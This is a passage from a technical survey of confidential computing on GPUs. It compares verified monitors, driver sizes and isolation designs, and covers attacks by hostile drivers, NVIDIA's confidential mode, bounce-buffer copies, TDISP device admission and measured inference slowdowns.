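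Another approach is to simplify the hardware. Yao, Seyed Talebi and colleagues (2023) designed a smartphone with physically separate parts for different programs. A few small, formally verified hardware components give a program exclusive access to the resources it needs. This leaves less software to verify but requires new hardware.

The main proofs and models differ in how much of the device they include:

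| Work | Property | Level | Device behaviour covered | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Only authorized I/O transfers occur | Model, design and generated assembly | I/O transfers | Hardware matches the model |
| Nemati | Memory isolation | Model and machine code | Concentrates on memory and caches | One core; hardware matches the model |
| Murray and colleagues | Information flows only as policy permits | C source | No DMA; no interrupts for partitions | One processor; correct compiler, assembly, startup code and hardware |
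| Li and colleagues | Secrecy and integrity of virtual machines' data | C and assembly source | Malicious DMA is in the threat model; IOMMU restricts it | Correct compiler and hardware model; safe initial state |
| Weerasena and colleagues | Confidentiality, integrity and availability | Model | Trusted device I/O excluded | AMD's hardware and firmware follow the specification |
| Haglund | Isolation of DMA | Model | DMA controllers, with USB as the example | Controller matches the model |

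### Why a monitor is easier to verify than a GPU driver

None of this work verifies a GPU driver or GPU firmware, and one reason is their size. Li and colleagues spent two person-years on KCore's 3,800 lines, and they report that CertiKOS, another verified kernel, took three person-years for 6,500 lines. At those rates, the 1.79 million lines of AMD's Linux GPU driver would take roughly 800 to 950 person-years. At the rate of seL4's first proof, they would take about 5,000. These comparisons are rough, because the proofs cover different properties and the effort might not grow in proportion to the code. AI systems that write proofs could also do much of the proof work.

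Even if proofs took less work, they would still need a precise statement of what the code should do. For a monitor that checks a table, the central rule can be short: a program may use a page only if the table lists that program as the page's owner. The monitor can apply this rule without checking whether the page contains a matrix or a video frame, or how the GPU will process it.

A GPU driver's correctness depends on the effects of thousands of commands and register settings, and often on their order. The manufacturer may not publish this information, and Honeycomb had to reconstruct its GPU's startup steps for that reason. If such a reconstruction is wrong, a proof based on it might not apply to the real GPU. Each new GPU could also require changes to the specification and proof, even if the monitor's rule about page ownership stayed the same.

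Drivers are easier to verify when their designers plan for it. *sDDF Design* (Heiser, Chubb and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework for seL4 drivers that states its assumptions about hardware explicitly and requires drivers to follow a set structure. One purpose is to make formal verification possible later, but this was still a goal in March 2024. Existing GPU drivers were developed within general-purpose operating systems and do not have this structure.

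Isolation does not always require a correct driver. SeKVM's theorem holds however the untrusted software behaves, and a monitor for GPU memory could have a similar theorem if every dangerous request had to pass through it. The driver could then crash or refuse to run a job, but could not give itself access to another program's pages. This argument doesn't apply to designs such as ACAI, which put the driver inside the protected virtual machine, where it can already read the user's data.

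GPU firmware is harder to exclude from the TCB. In Graviton, for example, the GPU's command processor enforces the isolation, and no separate monitor checks the processor. The processor's firmware would need its own proof, based on the manufacturer's code and an accurate model of the GPU.

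## Code counts and vulnerability records: the size of device drivers

Wu and colleagues leave the GPU driver out of GEVisor's TCB mainly because drivers are so large. Their figure for AMD's driver is from Linux 5.9, released in 2020, and the driver has more than doubled in size since then.

Linux news outlets have reported this growth for kernel versions 5.9 (Linux Adictos, *10% of the Linux kernel is already ... AMD territory*), 5.14 (*AMD's Modern Graphics Driver In Linux 5.14 Exceeds 3.3 Million Lines*), 7.0 (*Modern AMD Graphics Driver Surpasses Six Million Lines Of Code*, 2026) and 7.2 (OSTechNix). Panfrost, an open-source driver for Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones, is far smaller. Metzger, Markettos and colleagues (2025) counted the code in its version for CheriBSD, a research operating system, in *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes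 and CHERI Compartments*.

| Software | Lines | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AMD driver, Linux 5.9 (2020) | 1.79 million | Wu and colleagues |
| AMD driver, Linux 5.9 (2020) | 2.71 million | Linux Adictos |
| AMD driver, Linux 5.14 (2021) | Over 3.3 million | *AMD's Modern Graphics Driver In Linux 5.14 Exceeds 3.3 Million Lines* |
| AMD driver, only the code for one GPU, Linux 5.17 (2022) | 607,689 | Mai and colleagues |
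| AMD driver, Linux 7.0 (2026) | 6.0 million, or 5.2 million without comments and blank lines | *Modern AMD Graphics Driver Surpasses Six Million Lines Of Code* |
| AMD driver, Linux 7.2 (2026) | 6.35 million | OSTechNix |
| nouveau, for NVIDIA GPUs | 209,000 | Wu and colleagues |
| Panfrost, for Arm Mali GPUs | 3,209 | Metzger and colleagues |
| GEVisor | About 3,800 | Wu and colleagues |

Metzger and colleagues also write that one of Linux's GPU drivers, which they don't name, has more than three million lines. If they mean AMD's, the figure was already low in 2025, because that driver had about four million lines in 2023. The Linux kernel now has over 43 million lines, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026), so AMD's driver makes up about 15% of it.

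NVIDIA offers open-source and proprietary versions of its Linux kernel driver, both based on the same underlying code. According to the blog threedots.ovh, the main component compiles to 44 MB in the proprietary version and 6.3 MB in the open one. The open version needs firmware for the GPU System Processor, which probably accounts for part of the difference by doing work that the driver would otherwise do. The proprietary file also contains some of the GPU's other firmware. A smaller kernel driver therefore does not necessarily mean less code to trust.

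### Why the counts differ

The two figures for the same driver in Linux 5.9 differ by 920,000 lines. Wu and colleagues do not explain how they counted. Leaving out comments, blank lines or some header files could account for the gap.

Header files make the largest difference. Most of the recent growth in AMD's driver comes from automatically generated headers that describe each GPU. According to OSTechNix, Linus Torvalds, Linux's lead developer, pointed out that register definitions made up about a third of one large set of changes. A line that names a register is much less likely to contain a security bug than one that copies data into a buffer.

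A machine also runs only part of the driver. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* notes that many drivers load only if their hardware is present, and much of the code within AMD's driver is for GPUs the machine does not have. Mai and colleagues therefore counted only the essential code for their AMD RX 6900 XT. By their count, the driver is 160 times the size of GEVisor, compared with nearly 1,400 times by the count for Linux 7.0 without comments and blank lines. The smaller ratio is fairer and still supports Wu and colleagues' argument.

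Their argument does not hold for every GPU, because Panfrost is smaller than GEVisor. Panfrost relies on shared graphics code elsewhere in the kernel and on a large library outside it, but so do other Linux GPU drivers.

Lines of code are also a weak measure of risk. Metzger and colleagues show how an attacker who can alter a driver before its release could create a back door by adding two statements. The first finds the kernel's record of the process that called the driver, and the second sets that process's user ID to zero, which gives it full administrator rights. The harm a driver can do depends on what it can access, and the number of its functions that other programs can call partly determines how easily an attacker can exploit it.

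### Vulnerability records

Metzger and colleagues cite Google's count of Android zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. In 2023, Google recorded nine that let an attacker gain extra privileges, and four of these were in GPU drivers. That is a large share for one kind of driver, but the sample is small and limited to Android, so it is weak evidence of how often attackers exploit the drivers in AI servers.

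For larger GPUs, Metzger and colleagues cite a 2021 news report that AMD had fixed dozens of security bugs in its Windows 10 graphics driver. Mai and colleagues found five bugs in AMD's Linux driver, including two wrong settings for command queues and one access outside a hardware buffer. They found these while modelling how the driver starts a single GPU, which suggests that a wider search would find more.

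Vulnerability records understate the number of flaws because they include only those that somebody found and reported. Metzger and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot properly audit a closed-source driver. A proprietary driver may have few known vulnerabilities simply because it has had less scrutiny.

The effect of a driver bug on confidential computing depends on where the driver runs. The Android flaws let an ordinary program take over the system. GEVisor's threat model already assumes that the attacker controls the operating system, so such a bug gives the attacker nothing new. For GEVisor, the records mainly show that this assumption is realistic. In HIX and ACAI, the driver is on the protected side, so the same bug could expose users' data. It would be harder to exploit in ACAI because other customers cannot call the driver.

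### Glider: a smaller trusted driver

Designers can reduce the part of a driver that must be trusted. In *Glider*, Amiri Sani, Zhong and Wallach (2014) observed that much of a GPU driver manages memory and commands on behalf of applications. They moved this work into a library and gave each application its own copy, so a bug in the library mainly endangers the application that uses it. A smaller "device kernel" stays in the operating system's kernel and isolates applications from one another.

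The device kernel gives the GPU to one application at a time. It sets up the IOMMU so the GPU can reach only that application's pages in main memory, and it assigns the application a separate segment of the GPU's own memory. Before switching to another application, it waits for the current GPU program to finish, saves the registers and clears the GPU's caches.

This division works only if the hardware meets three conditions:

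- It can restrict which memory the device reaches for each application.
- The registers that the library uses cannot affect the isolation between applications.
- The kernel can easily tell which application an interrupt is for.

The code for display settings violates the second condition. To change a screen's resolution, software has to set voltages and clock speeds on the GPU, and a hostile library that could do this might damage the hardware. Amiri Sani and colleagues therefore left this code in the device kernel, where it makes up about half of the remaining code.

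For a fair comparison, they first removed the original drivers' code for other GPUs:

| | Radeon HD 6450 | Intel Ivy Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Original driver, lines | 55,000 | 39,000 |
| Glider's device kernel, lines | 36,000 | 24,000 |
| Original driver without headers | 34,000 | 30,000 |
| Device kernel without headers | 18,000 | 17,000 |
| Functions that applications can call, original | 56 | 68 |
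| Functions that applications can call, Glider | 9 | 7 |

The number of functions fell by 84% on the Radeon and 90% on the Intel GPU, much more than the number of lines. The drop in functions is probably more important, because each function gives an attacker another way to send harmful input to the trusted code.

Many AI servers have no screen, so they don't need the display code. Without it, the device kernels would have about 17,000 and 11,000 lines, still roughly three to five times as many as GEVisor. Current data-centre GPUs are far more complex than these two, so their device kernels might be larger.

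Glider multiplied matrices on the Radeon about as fast as the original driver, and small ones faster, because applications could call the library without entering the kernel. But the library had to keep checking memory to see whether the GPU had finished, which raised CPU use from 54% to 75% in one graphics test.

### A driver in a compartment

Metzger and colleagues instead moved almost the whole Panfrost driver out of the kernel and restricted what it could do. In one version, the driver runs as an ordinary process with its own address space. In the other, it runs in a compartment that uses CHERI, a processor extension that replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities. A capability contains an address, the limits of the memory it applies to, and permissions such as reading and writing. The processor blocks any access outside those limits, and software can narrow a capability but never widen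 it.

With CHERI, the driver and the applications can share an address space, because each holds capabilities only for its own memory and for memory that others have shared with it. The CPU therefore does less work switching between address spaces. An application can also pass the driver a capability for a message instead of copying the message.

Three parts stay in the kernel:

- **A page-table component (822 lines):** It controls the GPU's page tables and maps only pages that the kernel has allocated for GPU buffers. The driver cannot use the GPU to read arbitrary memory.
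- **An interrupt sandbox (1,020 lines):** It runs the urgent first step of the driver's interrupt handling as a small, restricted program.
- **A general framework (2,669 lines):** It connects the driver to the kernel's shared graphics code.

Together these have 4,511 lines, more than the 3,209-line driver that the researchers removed from the kernel, so the experiment did not reduce kernel code. Metzger and colleagues expect different GPU drivers to share the framework, so the saving would come with larger drivers. This is plausible, but Panfrost is the only driver they tested.

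They measured the extra running time on Morello, Arm's experimental CHERI processor, compared with the original kernel driver:

| | Ordinary process | CHERI compartment |
|---|---|---|
| Computing programs, average | 7.9% | 6% |
| Computing programs, worst case | 48.2% | 36.6% |
| Graphics programs, average | 5.5% | 5% |
| Graphics programs, worst case | 12.6% | 11.2% |

The researchers explain the wide range with a simple model, in which the added time is approximately:

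*s* × *t*

Here, *s* is the number of times the application submits work to the GPU, and *t* is the extra time per submission. If *t* is 0.1 milliseconds, 1,000 submissions add 100 milliseconds. This is a 50% increase for a job that originally took 200 milliseconds, but only 1% for one that took 10 seconds. An application can also hide the delay by submitting its next task while the GPU is still working on the last one. Large matrix multiplications should therefore slow down very little, while an AI model that runs many short GPU programs and waits for each one could slow down much more.

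The figures for the compartment are partly estimates. Programs in a shared address space could use the processor's branch prediction to attack one another, and the proposed defence needs a register that Morello does not have. The researchers simulated the defence's overhead by clearing the processor's pipeline at each switch. Their version of CheriBSD also could not yet revoke capabilities to memory that a program had freed.

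The GPU's registers are another weakness. The driver receives a capability for most of them but not for those that control the page tables. The researchers had no documentation for the Mali GPU, so they relied on register names that Panfrost's developers had reverse-engineered. They warn that early NVIDIA GPUs offered several indirect routes to registers and video memory, which could serve as a back door. Any monitor that filters a driver's register accesses has the same problem.

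### Protection from the driver or from the operating system

Glider and the compartments protect the operating system from its driver, but both rely on the operating system's kernel to enforce the separation, so neither protects an enclave's data if that kernel is hostile.

| Response | Examples | Driver-related code to trust | Protection from a hostile operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the driver | HIX, ACAI | Driver inside the protected side | Yes, unless an attacker can exploit the driver |
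| Shrink it | Glider | Device kernel of 24,000 to 36,000 lines | No |
| Put it in a compartment | Panfrost on Morello | 4,511 lines in the kernel | No |
| Distrust it and check what it does | GEVisor, Honeycomb | A monitor outside the driver | Yes, as far as the checks go |

The compartment might not protect applications' data from the driver. The driver process receives the file descriptors that applications use to access the GPU, and the framework lets it map GPU buffers into its own memory, so a hostile driver could probably read the data in them. Metzger and colleagues set out to stop an attacker from gaining kernel privileges rather than to protect this data.

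The methods could still be useful for confidential computing. A trusted hypervisor could take over the role of Glider's device kernel or of the page-table component, though the researchers did not build such a version.

### What a hostile driver can still do

An untrusted driver still prepares the GPU for everyone who uses it. Calling the driver "untrusted" is justified only if something else checks each task that could expose data, or makes the task harmless. GEVisor and Honeycomb differ considerably in how much they check:

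| Driver's task | GEVisor | Honeycomb |
|---|---|---|
| Start the GPU | No check described | Monitor compares each step with a model of a correct start |
| Load the GPU's firmware | Trusts the firmware | Relies on the GPU to check the firmware's signature |
| Create contexts and map buffers | Finds the buffers' physical addresses itself and restricts CPU access to them | Monitors control the command queues and the GPU's address spaces |
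| Write the GPU's page tables | No check of the driver's changes described | Monitor intercepts each change and checks who owns the page |
| Free GPU memory | Has the runtime erase the DMA and command buffers; no erasure of GPU memory described | Monitor records page ownership; no erasure described |
| Schedule work and handle interrupts | Excludes denial of service and side channels | Excludes denial of service and side channels |

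Because GEVisor uses late launch, the driver already controls the GPU when GEVisor starts. By then, a hostile driver could have left a program running on the GPU or created page-table entries for memory that the victim will use later. HIX resets the GPU before use, but Wu and colleagues do not describe a reset.

A hostile driver could also attack when a context is created, because the driver chooses the physical address of the command buffer. In HIX, the processor checks that this address belongs to the GPU. Wu and colleagues describe no similar check for GEVisor, so the driver might supply a network card's address instead. GEVisor would block other programs from reading that address, but the card would still receive the enclave's commands.

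The driver can also wait until the victim has finished, then assign any unerased GPU pages to a new context and read them there. This would not require access to the buffers that GEVisor protects.

Honeycomb has stronger defences against these attacks because its monitor observes the driver's MMIO accesses from the start. Its treatment of firmware is weaker, because a valid signature shows that the manufacturer produced the firmware, but not that it is free of faults. The driver also selects which file to load, so it could load an old signed version with a known flaw unless the GPU rejects outdated versions.

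GEVisor is small partly because it checks less than Honeycomb. Honeycomb's monitor for the driver and its sandbox have 9,376 lines of code, about two and a half times as many as GEVisor. The application's monitor has another 9,839, the validator for GPU programs has 12,299, and the supporting library for the Rust programming language has 50,864.

A TCB can still be large without the driver. Wu and colleagues estimate that StrongBox, which also excludes the driver from its TCB, has about 300,000 lines of trusted software. Most of the designs in their comparison have more trusted code than GEVisor, but they also differ in what they protect.

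### The runtime and the AI framework

GEVisor's count of 3,800 lines covers only the hypervisor. The GPU runtime inside the enclave must also be correct, because GEVisor relies on its reports. The AI framework (Darknet in GEVisor's tests) also runs on the protected side and can access the model and the user's data.

These components can be nearly as large as a driver. By Mai and colleagues' count, ROCm, AMD's standard GPU runtime, is about two-thirds the size of their GPU's driver code. A design that removed that driver from the TCB but kept ROCm would still leave a lot of code to trust.

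Honeycomb replaces ROCm with its own runtime of about 8,500 lines and counts it as untrusted, because the application's monitor checks every request the runtime makes to the GPU. These checks protect other applications on the same GPU, but they do not protect the application from its own runtime, which handles the application's data before the monitor encrypts it. A malicious runtime might send that data over the network instead of to the GPU.

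AI frameworks also make these designs harder to adopt. Honeycomb's test with NanoGPT used 67 GPU programs, which needed 1,529 preconditions in total. The researchers could generate many of these with a script, but making PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, load the validated programs was harder, and they eventually changed the runtime instead.

Most of the prototypes depend on open-source software that ordinary AI systems do not use. HIX and GEVisor rely on Gdev, and Glider's matrix tests used an open-source version of OpenCL, a standard for GPU computing. Morello's GPU had no working open-source version of OpenCL, so Metzger and colleagues rewrote their computing benchmarks by hand for OpenGL, a graphics standard.

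NVIDIA has published its kernel driver, but this removes only part of the obstacle. According to NVIDIA, the open kernel modules work only with GPU firmware and user-space components from the same driver release. Researchers can now change the kernel driver, but not the closed CUDA runtime, which they would have to modify for a design like GEVisor.

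## Deployed accelerators: protection in the device and its cost for AI

Customers can now buy GPUs with the kind of built-in protection that Graviton could only emulate. NVIDIA introduced its confidential mode with the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), for use with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the Blackwell generation's RTX PRO 6000, B200 and B300 also have this mode, and the B200 and B300 can use it across up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Rubin generation as the third with this protection.

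Large clouds have been slow to offer confidential mode on GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that in September 2025 only Azure and Google had confidential H100s in production, and that no cloud offered the mode on Blackwell's B100. Wang, Waqas and Smith tested Google's service, which requires a machine type with a single H100, in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

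Some smaller companies depend on the mode entirely. Verma and Drean (2026) write in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that their company, Tinfoil, runs every model it serves this way. VentureBeat cites an industry survey in which 18% of organizations used confidential computing in production and 57% were piloting it. The survey covers confidential computing in general, so use with GPUs may be much lower.

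### How a confidential GPU starts

NVIDIA has not published a full specification. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reconstructs the start-up of an H100 from exchanges between NVIDIA's software and the GPU. The host first assigns the GPU to a confidential virtual machine, which contains the driver. The GPU then goes through five stages:

1. **Secure boot:** A small security processor on the GPU starts from fixed code. The driver sends it firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the GPU. The security processor checks NVIDIA's signature before running this firmware.
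2. **Session keys:** The driver and the GPU System Processor agree on a shared secret using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard for authenticating devices and setting up keys. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from it for different kinds and directions of traffic.
3. **Firewall:** The GPU blocks the host from most of its registers and from the "compute protected region", which takes up most of the GPU's memory and holds the user's code and data.
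4. **Attestation:** A program in the virtual machine asks the GPU for a signed report with up to 64 measurements. It checks the GPU's certificates with NVIDIA and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's list of expected values.
5. **Release:** If the checks succeed, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work.

To test the firewall, the researchers read all 4.2 million four-byte positions in the H100's 16 MB register range. About 8% returned data with confidential mode off, but only 1,042 (0.02%) did with it on. NVIDIA has not fully documented what these are for, so outsiders cannot tell whether leaving them readable is safe.

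NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once and adds no delay to later requests. A service can also repeat it. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloud that rents out machines belonging to anonymous owners. Each virtual machine has an encrypted disk, and a key server releases the disk key only if Intel's TDX measurements match the expected ones.

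Once the machine is running, it puts the GPU's report inside the data that the CPU signs. The CPU's signature then shows that an approved virtual machine supplied that report. This helps join the two roots of trust, a problem SGXIO also faced. The machine repeats this about every 72 minutes with a fresh random number, so its owner cannot reuse an old report.

### Copies through a bounce buffer

Even after attestation, data still has to go through a bounce buffer, because the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory. To send the 16 MB matrix from the earlier example:

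1. NVIDIA's software in the virtual machine encrypts a piece of the matrix and adds an authentication code.
2. It places the encrypted piece in the bounce buffer.
3. One of the GPU's copy engines fetches the piece by DMA.
4. The copy engine checks the authentication code and decrypts the piece into the protected region.

The result returns by the same route under a different key. Both sides advance a counter after each encryption, so the check fails if the host replays an old piece. CUDA is closed source, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* infers parts of this sequence from the encryption functions that CUDA calls.

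Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, traced the copies on a B200 and found that they were split into pieces of about 517 KB. Large copies ran at about 10 GB per second because only one CPU core at a time encrypts data for each GPU. Using 16 threads instead of one halved the speed of copies to the GPU.

At the speed they measured for 16 MB transfers, moving the matrix would take about 1.8 milliseconds. It would take 0.3 milliseconds at the 55.7 GB per second that Verma and Drean measured on a B300 without protection. HIX's encryption would have added about 30 milliseconds on its much older hardware.

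Copy speed depends heavily on the method. Asad and Grunseid measured only 3.5 GB per second in a separate test. Verma and Drean measured 4 to 11 GB per second with "pinned" memory, which the operating system promises not to move, and 15 GB per second with ordinary memory. Pinned memory is normally faster, so software that uses it to speed up copies can become slower in confidential mode.

According to Verma and Drean, data in the GPU's own memory stays unencrypted, as in Graviton. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports the same for the H100 but describes Blackwell as encrypting this memory.

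### What the host still does

As in ACAI, the driver runs inside the virtual machine, so the user has to trust the driver and the guest operating system, along with the GPU's closed firmware. But existing CUDA applications can run unchanged.

The host's hypervisor still assigns the GPU and carries its encrypted data. It can detach the GPU or stop the virtual machine at any time, because neither NVIDIA's mode nor the CPU's protection guarantees availability. When the virtual machine releases the GPU, a reset deletes the keys and erases the GPU's memory before the host can access it again.

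Amazon's Nitro System instead requires customers to trust the hypervisor, so a GPU does not need a bounce buffer to protect data from it. The system runs customers' virtual machines on Amazon's own small hypervisor and moves networking and storage to separate cards. Amazon says that its staff have no way to log in to these machines or read customers' memory.

The customer, however, has to rely on Amazon's design and on outside audits. Amazon provides attestation for programs in its Nitro Enclaves, but the Nitro hypervisor produces the report, so the report is not independent evidence about that hypervisor. GEVisor's users also trust a hypervisor, but the TPM signs that hypervisor's measurement.

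### A direct path into private memory

Bounce buffers would be unnecessary if the processor could safely let the GPU into private memory. Three standards work together to make this possible. SPDM authenticates the device, and Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protects traffic on the PCI Express link in hardware. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) controls when the device may join the protected machine:

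1. A trusted security manager on the processor's side uses SPDM to check the device's identity and agree on keys.
2. The processor and the device use those keys to encrypt and authenticate their traffic with IDE.
3. The host asks to attach the device to the virtual machine. TDISP puts the device in a LOCKED state, which fixes its configuration.
4. The virtual machine requests a report on the device and its configuration. If it accepts them, the device moves to the RUN state and can access private memory.

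The notes on these functions in the Linux kernel's *PCI/TSM* code describe the last step as the virtual machine accepting the device into its own trusted boundary. Locking comes before the check because the host could otherwise show the virtual machine a safe configuration and then change it, much as in the MMIO mapping attack.

In Intel's version, TDX Connect, the trusted TDX Module manages the device's address translations and the IOMMU enforces them, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. A bit in each packet marks trusted traffic. In AMD's version, SEV-TIO, the IOMMU keeps a table of each device's security attributes. These tables serve a similar purpose to GEVisor's MRtable, but the host's hypervisor cannot change them. Arm's version extends CCA so that realms can admit devices, much as ACAI proposed.

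Linux support was still incomplete in mid-2026. Kardashevskiy (2026), in the patch series *Implement SEV-TIO PCIe TDISP (phase2)*, lists four stages:

1. Encrypt the link.
2. Lock the device and let the guest accept it.
3. Open private memory and device registers.
4. Add device attestation.

Linux 6.19 included the first stage for AMD but only a skeleton of the TDISP functions, according to the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'*. AMD's patches for the second stage followed in February 2026.

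Intel was further behind. In March, Xu (2026) proposed link encryption for TDX Connect in *PCIe Link Encryption Establishment via TDX platform services* and called the plan to include it in Linux 7.1 "quite aggressive". In June, some groundwork by Gao (2026), *Introduce a "tdx_host" device*, entered Linux's TDX development branch. Arm's developers were also working on the shared Linux code.

The GPU's software must also support the direct path. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* cites release notes for NVIDIA's 590 driver, which limited Hopper and Blackwell GPUs to bounce buffers. Asad and Grunseid, and Verma and Drean, tested B200 and B300 systems with the later 595 driver, and these still used bounce buffers in June 2026. Customers therefore get the speeds of the older bounce-buffer path from these GPUs.

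### How much data crosses the CPU link

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each. They take up 140 GB, which fits in the 183 GB of usable memory on one B200. A user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and receives an answer of 500 tokens.

Each token is represented by a four-byte number, so the prompt and answer together take 34 KB. Verma and Drean write that a few kilobytes, mostly control data, cross the link for each new token. At 4 KB per token, generating the whole answer sends about 2 MB across the link.

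Other ways of serving a model move much more. While it works, a language model keeps a record of the conversation called the key-value cache. For a model shaped like Llama 3.3 70B, each token's record takes up:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

For each token, each of the model's 80 layers stores 8 groups of 128 numbers for keys and the same amount for values, at two bytes per number. The record for 8,000 tokens takes up about 2.6 GB. A server that moves idle conversations to main memory has to send this record back to the GPU when the user returns.

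Training across several servers also moves a lot of data. Suppose eight servers each train a copy of the model, divided among eight GPUs. After each step, the servers have to combine their gradients, the corrections calculated for each weight, which also take up 140 GB. With a common method called ring all-reduce, each of *n* servers sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times this amount:

2 × 7/8 × 140 GB = 245 GB

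Each GPU therefore has to send about 31 GB. In confidential mode, this data goes through the CPU on its way to the network.

| Task | Data per GPU | Time at 10 GB/s | Time at 55.7 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer one prompt, with weights already on the GPU | 2 MB | 0.2 ms | 0.04 ms |
| Restore an 8,000-token conversation | 2.6 GB | 0.26 s | 0.05 s |
| Load the model | 140 GB | 14 s | 2.5 s |
| Send gradients for one training step | 31 GB | 3.1 s | 0.55 s |

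These are minimum times for the CPU link and exclude any network delay. The time to load the model matters little if the server then runs for days, but a server that often switches between models would repeat that delay at each switch. Neither the table nor Asad and Grunseid's tests include the time to start and attest the virtual machine.

### Why inference still slows down

By this calculation, a confidential GPU with its weights already loaded should be almost as fast as an unprotected one. Some are, but many are much slower, because every crossing adds a delay that does not depend on how much data it carries.

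The CPU launches each GPU program by sending a command through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 15.7 microseconds per launch on a B200 with protection and 3.45 without. With vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, each new token needed about 185 launches. At 12 extra microseconds each, they add 2.2 milliseconds per token, or 1.1 seconds for a 500-token answer. Those 1.1 seconds are thousands of times longer than the 0.2 milliseconds for moving the data.

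CUDA graphs reduce this overhead by recording a sequence of launches that the CPU can then start with one command. In a small test program with about 181 launches per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long without graphs and 1.04 times as long with the whole step in one graph. Real serving programs often split a step into several graphs, so they benefit less.

The other large slowdown comes from reading each new token back to the CPU. Normally, the serving program requests the copy and prepares the next step while it waits. In confidential mode, the request can block the program until the copy is complete, leaving the GPU idle. NVIDIA's changes to SGLang, another serving program, move this wait to a separate thread. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, this reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection.

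These two overheads explain most of the variation in published results. Yin and Wang (2026) found in *The Serialized Bridge* that matrix multiplication on a B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed in confidential mode, while language-model serving lost 13% to 27% of its throughput.

In the following table, the baseline is the same model on the same type of hardware with confidential mode off:

| Model | Hardware and serving software | Simultaneous requests | Effect of confidential mode | Source |
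|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 H200, TensorRT-LLM | 1 to 64 | 74% to 35% more time per token | *EnclaveX* |
| Mistral 7B | 1 H100 | 100 | 14% fewer requests per second | Wang and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 31B, short prompts | 1 B300, vLLM | 8 | 22% less throughput | Verma and Drean |
| Gemma 4 31B, long prompts | 1 B300, vLLM | 8 | 11% less throughput | Verma and Drean |
| Kimi K2.6, short prompts | 8 B300s, vLLM | 1 | 48% less throughput | Verma and Drean |
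| Kimi K2.6, long prompts | 8 B300s, vLLM | 32 | 30% less throughput | Verma and Drean |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 B200, standard SGLang | 64 | 39% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 B200, modified SGLang | 1 to 32 | Less than 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200s, modified SGLang | 32 | About 3% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3.5-397B | B300 server, modified SGLang | 4 to 256 | 1% to 7.5% less throughput | NVIDIA |

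Larger batches usually reduce the performance loss, and larger models can too, because the GPU does more work for each launch. Software matters at least as much, and the best results come from versions modified for confidential mode. Honeycomb's 2% slowdown for a language model was in the same range as these results, while GEVisor's image-recognition tests took 54% longer than without protection, but both ran on different hardware.

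Wang and colleagues report in their abstract that token throughput fell by 17.7% for Mistral 7B and 21.1% for a larger model, but they divided the difference by the slower speed in confidential mode. Dividing by the normal speed, as is usual for a loss, gives 15.0% and 17.5%. They also sent Mistral 10 requests per second, although it never completed more than about 1.5 per second in their other test. Their figures for the delay before the first token therefore probably reflect a long queue more than the time added by encryption.

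NVIDIA's headline figure of 98% of normal performance matches only its better results. Its unprotected baseline also ran without symmetric memory, an SGLang option that can speed up communication between GPUs. If that option would have made the baseline faster, the real loss is larger than the table shows.

Most of these authors also have a commercial interest in the result. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, Tinfoil sells confidential inference, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. But some of them published unflattering results too. Tinfoil's figures for unmodified software are much less favourable than NVIDIA's, and Asad and Grunseid found losses of 34% to 39% with standard SGLang.

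Some techniques for speeding up inference work badly in confidential mode. In speculative decoding, the server predicts several tokens ahead and checks them together, which adds exchanges between the CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead of confidential mode on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

### Communication between GPUs

When a model is divided among several GPUs, the GPUs exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. Hopper's multi-GPU mode, called Protected PCIe, leaves this traffic unencrypted, while Blackwell encrypts it.

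On four B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced the speed of large direct copies by 11% to 18%. The speed of all-reduce, which combines results from every GPU, fell from 185 to 156 GB per second, a drop of 16%, though their table lists it as 10%. Encryption slowed small writes more, raising their delay from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

Encryption is probably not the main cause of that delay. Verma and Drean measured an extra 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt NVLink. They suspect that the GPU's closed firmware does extra work to set up each exchange.

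NVLink switches can normally add up results from several GPUs as the data passes through, but they have to read the data to do this. Blackwell's confidential mode, unlike Hopper's, treats the switches as untrusted, so it turns this feature off and the GPUs have to do the additions themselves.

Using fewer GPUs can therefore reduce the loss. For MiniMax-M2.7, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 3% with eight B200s and 1.5% with four, and the four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight. The loss was also smaller for longer answers, because most of the encrypted traffic comes from processing the prompt. On eight GPUs, it was 14.4% for 256-token answers and about 1% to 4% for 2,048-token answers.

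### Training on eight GPUs

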